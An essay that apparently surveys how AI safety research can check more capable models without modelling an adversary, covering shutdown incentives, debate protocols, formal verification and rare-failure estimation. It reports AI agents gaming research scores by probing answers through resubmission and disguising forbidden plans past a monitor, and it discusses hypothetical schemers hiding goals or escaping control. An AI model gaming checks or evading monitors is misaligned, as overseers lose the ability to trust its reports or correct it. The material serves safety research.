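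An agent with an even chance of seizing the channel will obey, and its programmers may conclude that they have trained it well. If they then improve its engineering skills until its chance is 90%, it will seize the channel, even though its goals have not changed and it has never borne anyone ill will. The programmers could not have learned this by testing its behavior at the lower skill level, unless they had also asked what it would do if it were more capable.

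Designers can sometimes remove such an incentive once they have seen it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes current-RF optimization, in which an agent judges possible futures by its current reward function (RF), the rule that turns events into rewards. The agent gains nothing by rewriting the function to give higher rewards, because the current function would not count them. It could still gain by feeding false inputs to the sensors that the function relies on, so the designer has to look for other opportunities to tamper.

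A commenter on Arbital's page objected that the analogy conflates two problems. In the first, designers ask for X and dislike what happens when a system really maximises X, as with AIXI. In the second, they train a system for X and get one that pursues Y, which correlated with X during training. The commenter accepted that both problems are real but did not see why the second resembles security. The reply was that a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y may deliberately pretend to pursue X. This is what the laboratory fears about N+1, and such a system would be an actual adversary. But whether training produces such a system is an empirical question that the comparison with cryptography cannot settle.

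### Designing the adversary out

Arbital distinguishes between security that stops a little brother from reading one's files, security that stops major governments, and security that stops superintelligences from getting what they want. It considers the last unobtainable, so it does not recommend trying to outwit a superintelligence. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* instead proposes designing AI systems so that the operators and the AI never come into conflict. If an AI has an off-switch, for example, designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. No part of the system should be searching for ways to outwit its makers, even if they expect the search to fail.

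Guards and disconnected networks still have a place as fallbacks. A nuclear power plant has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but its operators do not expect a meltdown. Similarly, designers who have cut an AI off from the internet should be astonished if it tries to get out, and should look for which of their assumptions was wrong.

If this worked perfectly, nobody would need an adversary model of the finished system. The trouble is in getting there, as Arbital's own discussion of the shutdown button makes clear. An AI that has been switched off cannot fetch coffee, so an AI whose job is to fetch coffee has a reason to interfere with the button. Designers might try several repairs:

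- They make the AI want the button to exist. It then wants the button to exist and nobody to press it.
- They make it want the button pressed whenever the operators want to press it. It then has a reason to influence what the operators want.
- They make it want to shut down once someone presses the button. It may then build a second agent to fetch the coffee.
- They try to stop it from thinking about the button at all. But the button is really there, so any good model of the AI's surroundings will tend to include it.

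The designers find each flaw by asking what a capable agent with that goal would do, so they are using an adversary model. The principle has moved this modeling from the system's operation to its design. Arbital calls how to implement the principle a major open problem.

The move still makes the work easier. The designer chooses which goal to consider instead of inferring it from the behavior of something that may be hiding it, and nothing yet exists that could react to the designer's precautions. The designer needs only a general account of what an agent with that goal would want. Arbital suggests asking whether the AI would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything, which avoids having to estimate its abilities. An AI that fails this test is safe only while it is weak.

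These advantages shrink when nobody writes the goal down. The laboratory trains N+1 on examples and rewards, and finds out afterwards what it has made. The laboratory can adopt the non-adversarial principle as an aim, but it still has to check whether training achieved that aim, and a model that turned out badly may work against that check. The principle also applies to how the staff train N. If they reward N for reports that reviewers rate highly, they may create a search for reports that reviewers rate too highly, which the principle warns against.

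### Does machine learning resemble security at all?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that intuitions from computer security transfer badly to machine learning. A rocket will explode if engineers arbitrarily double the size of its fuel tanks, but neural networks tend to get better when engineers make them bigger. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic protocol will usually make it produce nonsense or give it a crippling flaw. Pope compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, where analogies with bouncing balls are misleading.

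Pope's main argument is that training a model, unlike defending against attackers, involves no opponent who adapts. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and change their methods. A training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time will go on doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training, does not adapt to defeat the method. Users do attack ChatGPT, but ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself. Pope also thinks an AI can have good values without resisting every attack. Enough pain or hunger could make any human behave badly, but people try to stay out of such situations, and an AI with good values could do the same.

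Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would create a hostile intelligence. He argues that this possibility does not make current work on values adversarial, because an AI that does not exist yet cannot interfere with that work. He recommends that we avoid creating hostile systems. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky wants the same thing but thinks it is much harder to do.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* replies that training can work against what developers want whether or not anyone is hostile. Developers rely on assumptions about their data, their training process and what a model is likely to learn from them. A superintelligence learns better than they do, so if an assumption is false, it can learn that fact or something that follows from it. Training then pushes the system towards behavior that fits the facts, while the developers want behavior that fits their assumption.

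Suppose developers are training a superhuman programmer by rewarding fast code and penalising every security hole they find. If it writes a program with a hole they cannot detect, they give it full marks, and so reward it for writing holes they cannot detect. The essay compares this with an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects for low numbers of adults. In some groups the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae, while in others the insects took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade had no adversary, but there were many ways to meet his criterion and he had thought of only some of them.

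A reader of the essay doubted that a system's ability to discover a false assumption is generally what causes the harm. A reactor built on a mistaken assumption can fail without understanding anything, and an intelligent system might notice that an assumption will fail and either do nothing about it or tell people.

The essay does show a weakness in Pope's 99% figure. Developers can count only the failures they detect, so if training favours undetectable failures, the true figure may be lower than the measured one. But the essay does not show that training adapts to each new precaution as a burglar would. To guard against failures they cannot detect, developers need to understand well what their rewards encourage, but they do not have to imagine a hostile mind.

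Even if the 99% figure is correct, a 1% chance that each new generation of models turns out badly, independent of the others, means an almost 10% chance that at least one in ten does. The staff would need to find out which one, and that model might have reason to hide. Pope is therefore most persuasive about training a model to have good values and least persuasive about checking whether the training worked, since the checking may face an adversary even when the training does not.

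### Sorting the tasks

In the table below, a task faces an adversary if some person or system can respond to the work and benefits when the work fails. The right-hand column uses the three grades of adversary model introduced earlier: a limit, a general account and a simulation.

| Task | Is an adversary present? | Adversary model the work needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing known faults | Not if the target shows the fault openly when tested | None of the target |
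| Theory | No; a theorem does not react to the person proving it | None, or the limit that the theorem assumes |
| Interpretability | Only if the target can learn to mislead the tool | None at first; a general account if the target has reason to mislead the tool |
| Designing tests | Possibly, since the target may recognise a test and behave differently | A general account |
| Red teaming | Yes, where outsiders will attack the finished system; the helper plays their part | A general account of the attackers |
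| Auditing for hidden goals | The auditor has to assume so | A general account, and a limit on what the target can alter |
| Judging the whole body of evidence | Indirectly, through any evidence that a schemer could have influenced | A general account of how the evidence might mislead |

No row requires a detailed simulation. A red teamer can test an attack on the target, and an auditor can run the target in as many situations as the budget allows. Simulation would be most valuable for a situation that nobody can stage convincingly, such as a real opportunity for N+1 to escape human control. But by Vinge's principle, a helper weaker than N+1 could not provide that simulation, so the staff would have to rely on a general account, with less confidence.

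Whether interpretability research faces an adversary depends heavily on how the laboratory organises its work, more so than for the other tasks. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a main system is more likely to exploit a helper system if it has an incentive to do so (as when the helper's output serves as its training signal), understands its own situation, or has more computing power to develop an exploit. Exploitation is less likely if the main system is trained towards a goal largely independent of the helper's output. The essay's example is a helper that looks for unintended goals inside the main system. The staff can therefore have model N read the internals of model N+1 with relatively little fear of manipulation, provided that they do not also train N+1 to look good to N. If they do, the task will face an adversary, because training will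 favour any internal arrangement that N mistakes for a good one.

Test design needs a general account of the target even when the target has no hidden goal, because a target that recognises a test can spoil it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of a helper that saves its evaluation for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. Models can also detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a helper's writing may reveal that a situation is artificial in ways a human reviewer would not think to check. To avoid this, N needs to consider what N+1 can see and would infer, but not how N+1 would plan a takeover.

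The same paper also divides tasks into crisp ones, whose success experts can reliably verify, and fuzzy ones, about which reasonable experts may disagree. This division is independent of whether a task is adversarial. Finding a flaw that a colleague has planted in a program is adversarial because the colleague hid it, and crisp because the colleague can say whether the answer is right. Deciding whether ten honest papers together show that N+1 is safe is fuzzy, and would remain hard even if nobody had tried to mislead anyone. Some tasks that look crisp contain fuzzy ones. For example, a helper that runs automated red teaming has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the environment and how to interpret the results. A laboratory deciding which tasks to give N should therefore ask both whether a task involves an adversary and whether anyone can check the result.

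### Repairing faults that benchmarks can measure

Fixing known faults does well on both counts, and researchers have tested it the most directly. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reported on ten faults, including flattery, unsupported claims, leaks of private information and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, the experimenters chose a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that clearly had it. They gave five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to train the fault out of the model.

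Each agent read a survey of earlier research and its fellow agents' results, then proposed a training method. Before seeing how the method performed, it had to describe it in a short paper, so that it could not invent a rationale afterwards. One automated monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. The agent then trained the target and sent it to a separate evaluator.

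The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half of the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined the shares using their geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method scored zero overall if it left any benchmark no better than before. An agent therefore could not succeed by overfitting to a single test.

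For all ten faults, the top method improved the target on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in nearly all the experimenters' comparisons with Petri, in which an AI auditor invents new situations and talks to the model over several turns.

For comparison, the experimenters collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. In a further comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

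The experimenters acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. A better test would let human researchers run experiments for the same 48 hours. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the humans, so a laboratory might prefer the agents even if they did slightly worse in a fair contest.

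Despite its name, the work on deception shows why these tasks don't require modeling an adversary. The target, a model with two billion parameters, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia. But it may name another city if the user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear, or asks it to continue a document that contains the mistake. The agents' best method trained the model on pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. Because this was the only difference, the model learned to accept the true statement and correct the false one. The method closed 82% of the gap. The model said things it had the knowledge to reject, but it didn't try to hide this from the benchmarks, so the agents could treat its lying like any other fault.

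The repairs had side effects that the study's safeguards were too coarse to exclude. A method failed the check on general abilities only if it lowered scores by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points or more. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The experimenters also did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would usually undergo.

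The trial mentioned earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8, was closer to the laboratory's situation because the target was slightly more capable than the helper on a general index. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on the Petri audit, seven points below the released model. Evidently, a helper can improve a slightly more capable target when the faults are known and an audit can measure them. The result does not cover alignment in general, because the training and measurement were limited to the ten faults.

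### Optimizing a research metric

Earlier in the year, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), had given AI agents a more open research problem, which was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

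performance gap recovered = (method's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 0.97 of it, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Each agent had a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Agents without assigned starting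 points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

The 0.97 overstates what the agents discovered, because they could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked and keep the best. Tests on new material are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it scored about double the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of particular models and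 datasets.

The agents exploited the scoring system too. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and checked whether the score rose. If it did, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five answers they were least sure of. On the programming problems, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge to see whether it worked, without using the teacher or the student. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched some, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

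This is AIXI's problem on a small scale, because the agents found ways to raise the score without improving the methods it was supposed to measure. In the August study, the experimenters found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer by disguising it. These figures include only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the experimenters note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

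A task can therefore involve an adversarial helper even when its target is not an adversary. In that case, the staff need an adversary model because they have to ask how N might earn a high score without doing the work. They can address much of this problem by restricting N, for instance by keeping the correct answers on a machine it cannot reach and testing its methods on data it has never seen. N does not need to think about hostile minds to do the job well. If anything, an N that thought about how to defeat a scoring system would be a worse choice for the job.

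Neither experiment included a target with any reason to resist. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the weak teacher made honest mistakes, and the student did not try to exploit them. A scheming student could do well on every question the teacher could judge and misbehave only on the rest, so a high score would not rule out scheming. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and that the result does not make current models "general-purpose alignment scientists".

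*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* proposes a way to predict faults that nobody has seen yet and that therefore have no benchmark. Researchers would train a model on the history of earlier systems, using what was known about each generation to predict the faults that appeared in the next. Its predictions might help researchers decide which tests to build for the next system without simulating that system's reasoning. However, the history would include only faults that people eventually noticed, so the model would have little data on faults that earlier systems had successfully concealed.

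## Proving a system safe without imagining the attacker

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every opponent or input in a stated class. The proof covers anything an opponent in that class could do, so nobody has to predict what a particular one will do. The only model of the opponent is the description of the class, which is usually a limit on the opponent's powers.

Cryptographers work this way. They often prove that anyone who could break a certain cipher could also solve a certain mathematical problem, such as factoring the product of two huge primes. They then assume that no attacker can solve that problem in a practical amount of time. If that assumption is true, even an attacker who is far cleverer than the cryptographer and has a plan nobody else has thought of will fail to break the cipher in a practical amount of time.

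### Checking a matrix product

Some guarantees hold even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Suppose N+1 multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), and the staff want N to check the answer without repeating the multiplication. Each entry in the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. With A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]], where each inner bracket is a row, the top left entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the full product is [[19,22],[43,50]]. N+1 returns C = [[19,22],[43,51]], which has one wrong entry.

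The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a quick check for this situation. N tosses a coin for each column of C to get a vector r, a list of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is right, the two always match. With the false C, the four possible vectors give these results:

| Vector r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Does r expose the error? |
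|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | No |
| (1,0) | (19,43) | (19,43) | No |
| (0,1) | (22,50) | (22,51) | Yes |
| (1,1) | (41,93) | (41,94) | Yes |

Half the vectors expose this error, and at least half expose any other wrong answer. If C is wrong, the true product minus C has some nonzero entry d. Multiplying the row containing d by r gives a sum that includes d times the coin toss for that column. Whatever the other tosses were, changing this one from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d, so the sum cannot be zero both times, and N sees a mismatch whenever the sum is not zero. A wrong answer therefore survives each round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million.

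For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take about 60 million at most. The bound holds however clever N+1 is, provided that N draws the vector after N+1 has fixed its answer, and that N+1 can't predict the coin tosses or interfere with N's arithmetic. If N+1 knew that N would use (1,0), for example, it could put its error in the second column. Engineers can enforce these conditions, and N does not have to reason as N+1 does. So the second premise of the argument against AI helpers is false for this task, although a matrix product is much easier to define than good behavior.

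### Interactive proofs and debate

An interactive proof extends the idea to claims that the checker, or verifier, cannot test alone. The verifier asks a more capable prover unpredictable questions. For example, a colour-blind person can find out whether two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The person shows a friend both balls, hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. A friend who sees two colours will always be right. If the balls are the same colour, even a highly intelligent friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

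*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the prover an opponent. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Counting primes shows how this could work. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. There are 15 primes below 50 and 10 from 50 to 99, so to reach 26 she must give a false count for at least one half. If she claims 11 for the upper half, her opponent, Bob, chooses that half and she has to split it again. After at most seven splits, she is making a false claim about a single number. If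 she says that 99 is prime, the judge only has to check that 99 is 3 × 33. For the roughly 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the same procedure takes 100 splits.

Bob looks for the false claim, so the judge doesn't have to. A debate of two statements tests whether there exists a statement by Alice such that, for all replies by Bob, the judge still agrees with her. The designer of a secure system faces a problem of the same form, and in debate a capable opponent handles the hard "for all" part.

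Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE for a judge with limited time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single adviser's answer can settle questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE. Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies, since real judges and AI systems are not idealised algorithms. They also ran a small experiment in which a program acted as the judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

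The laboratory could have two copies of N+1 debate whether some code contains a security hole, with N or a staff member as judge. The judge would not need to be as capable as N+1, because each copy would face an opponent that is. But the theorem assumes that both copies try to win. If they share a hidden goal, one may have a reason to lose on purpose.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Unlike perfect debaters, real ones cannot find every flaw in an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims too hard for anyone to check.

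Suppose Alice claims in a debate that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't find out which without factoring the number, which nobody can do in practice. He picks a range, probably the wrong one, and loses, even though both debaters knew that the argument contained a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such arguments have already arisen naturally in experiments.

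*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes an earlier proposal, in which an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation even when the dishonest one uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large program, this means documenting how and why every part works.

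Prover-estimator debate avoids this by giving the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until the subclaims are simple enough for a human to judge.

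Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low. Suppose she makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick at the next level, his estimate is off by at most 0.01. So she gains very little from a flaw she cannot find herself.

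Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win this game against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who wins on average, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, and how much more depends heavily on *q*, the number of subclaims at each step. One factor in the formula is *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.

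An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cause only small doubts about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to reverse a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. The protocol takes less work than writing out the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. Security arguments tend to depend on every subclaim, because a system is secure only if every route of attack is closed, so the protocol may reduce the work least on the questions that worry the laboratory most.

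The guarantee covers every strategy Alice might adopt, but only on average over the questions. At 99.99% accuracy, Alice can still give 100 wrong answers in a million, and a schemer would choose those 100 carefully. The theorem also assumes the human's final verdict is correct.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error. Since experts can make such a mistake in a safety proof, there is a good case for having a computer check the proof.

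### Machine-checked proofs about software

In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification of what a program should do and a proof that it does so, and a second program checks every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing these proofs is an excellent job for language models. It does not matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately. The laboratory could therefore use a proof from N, or even from N+1, without trusting either.

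People can rely on such a proof without understanding it. *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that six checkers have accepted it.

Until recently, verification was rare because proofs took so much work to write. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*, the proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

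In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could establish this.

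The proofs apply to single-threaded programs that are compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and run with a fixed amount of memory. They also assume that Linux behaves as the researchers modeled it. The project took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, cites about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a region of memory.

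The few weeks of AI work mostly gave a weaker guarantee than the 20 person-years spent on seL4. The seL4 proof covers everything in the kernel's specification, whereas a program proved never to crash may still give the wrong answer every time. If N+1 had planted a back door in one of the 123 libraries, the library could still have passed as long as the back door did not make it crash. The project included at least one stronger result. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard.

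Other researchers are extending the method to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers. Like the Theorem proofs, it concerns the compiled program rather than the code a programmer wrote, so people who rely on it do not have to trust the compiler to translate that code correctly.

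### Proving the wrong theorem

A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that nobody can verify a property without first having one.

Tolmach and Klaus give a small example of how this goes wrong. Researchers asked an AI translator to put a deliberately false inference, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", into formal language. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The translator wrote a theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic any claim about numbers that don't exist is true, so a checker would accept a proof of the theorem. The researchers found that every specialised translator they tested made changes of this kind without flagging them.

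The problem also affects published work. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files accompanying OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Tolmach and Klaus describe a study in which the computer accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

These are mostly honest mistakes, but Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. If the staff ask N to prove that N+1's code is secure and let N decide what "secure" means, they have given the most important part of the job to a system they may not trust. It would be safer for people to write or review the statement, which may take a page, and leave the 600,000 lines of proof to N.

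A proof can also fail because the model it relies on leaves something out. The proof for the password machine described earlier was correct but did not cover how long the program took to answer. AI systems make subtler omissions. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across many computers. Claude returned essentially a textbook description of the algorithm Etcd is based on, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus report that when leading AI systems wrote models of real programs, the models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

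Proofs about compiled programs avoid some of this, because they deal with the instructions the machine will run. But *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that people still have to trust the formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants people to say which properties of a piece of software have been proved, instead of calling it "formally verified". He adds that even seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert turned out to have bugs.

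### A property without a definition

The laboratory would most like to prove that N+1 is not deceptive, but researchers have no accepted formal definition of the term. The obvious candidates all fail:

- "N+1 never causes a false belief" is too strict, since an honest forecast that turns out wrong would break the rule.
- "N+1 never makes a statement that it represents as false" is too lax, because a system can mislead people with a careful selection of truths. It also assumes that someone can find out what N+1 represents.
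- Shi and colleagues' criteria, which require that the system choose a falsehood because it serves an objective, are closer to what people mean. But nobody knows how to write "because it serves an objective" as a condition on billions of numbers in a neural network.

Debate uses a human verdict in place of a definition, so its guarantee is only as good as the judge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took another approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. ARC looked for a training method that would make a model report what it knows, even in the worst case.

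"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera so that the footage looks normal. The AI's internal model may still include the theft, so the designers want to train a "reporter", an extra component that uses this model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

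Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a training method by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker describes a plausible way in which it could produce a bad reporter. A simplified version goes like this:

- **Builder:** Train the reporter on thousands of scenes in which people can tell what happened, and reward correct answers.
- **Breaker:** The reporter may learn to work out what a person watching the screen would believe, and give that as its answer. It would be right about every training scene and wrong whenever the screen is misleading.
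- **Builder:** Favour simple reporters, in the hope that reading the AI's internal model is simpler than imitating a person.
- **Breaker:** The AI's internal model may be so large and so unlike human concepts that imitating a person is simpler.

The breaker only has to describe a reporter that fits all the training data and gives bad answers elsewhere. It doesn't have to show that training is likely to produce that reporter, or think like a superhuman mind. This kind of general account of how things might go wrong was enough to defeat simple proposals before anyone spent money on training, and a helper much weaker than N+1 could act as the breaker.

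A proposal survives the game when the breaker runs out of objections. Unlike a proof, this does not rule out a flaw that the breaker failed to imagine. Christiano, Cotra and Xu did not find a proposal that survived every counterexample, so the game has been more useful for rejecting bad proposals than for confirming good ones.

### Estimating failures too rare to find

In its later work, ARC aims for a probability instead of a guarantee. Suppose N+1 performs ten million tasks a day and sabotages one in every ten million. A test of 100,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of finding no sabotage, but in use N+1 would sabotage about one task a day. The staff want to know the sabotage rate without having to find an example.

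*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares two approaches to this problem in small models. The first searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for how rarely those inputs normally occur. The second runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a curve to the internal quantities that determine the output, and extrapolates. Suppose a model fails when an internal score exceeds 5, and the scores on ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten thousand samples will almost certainly include no failure, but the curve implies a failure rate of about one in 3.5 million.

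Searching worked better than extrapolating. The best search method had an average error score of 2.2 in one model and 3.2 in another, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best extrapolation method.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both search and extrapolation. For the rarest outputs, a search often finds no input that produces them, so the estimated probability is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability, because extreme values in a model's internal quantities distort the fit. An estimate of zero is the more dangerous mistake for the laboratory, since it makes the system look safe. Another option is to divide a rare event into stages. An event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six stages, each with a one in ten chance of following from the one before. Researchers can estimate a one in ten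 chance from a modest number of samples.

These methods don't require N to guess what would trigger the failure, but they do require a precise description of the inputs that N+1 will meet and an automatic way to recognise a failure. If N+1 is waiting for a real chance to escape, and the description includes no such chance, a low estimate does not measure what N+1 would do with one. The estimate also offers little protection against a person who can choose the inputs.

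### Whether stating the theorem is most of the problem

Yudkowsky's objection to safety by proof is that stating the right theorem is most of the problem. In one of his Arbital entries, he imagines a sealed-off superintelligence that can only produce mathematical proofs for a trusted checker. People learn from the checker only whether a given statement has a proof. Yudkowsky thinks people might be able to build such a device safely, but he doesn't see how to use it to save the world. For N+1, the theorem would have to be something like "running this system will not lead to a catastrophe". Anyone who could define "catastrophe" and describe the world precisely enough to prove this would already have done much of the work of alignment.

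The laboratory can still benefit from much smaller theorems. "No program on this machine can alter the logs" and "this process cannot open a network connection" are statements about ordinary software that engineers know how to write down. Proving them would give the staff good reason to believe in limits they would otherwise have to assume. If AI systems write the proofs, the laboratory might be able to do this for most of the software around N+1, even if it can prove nothing about N+1's goals.

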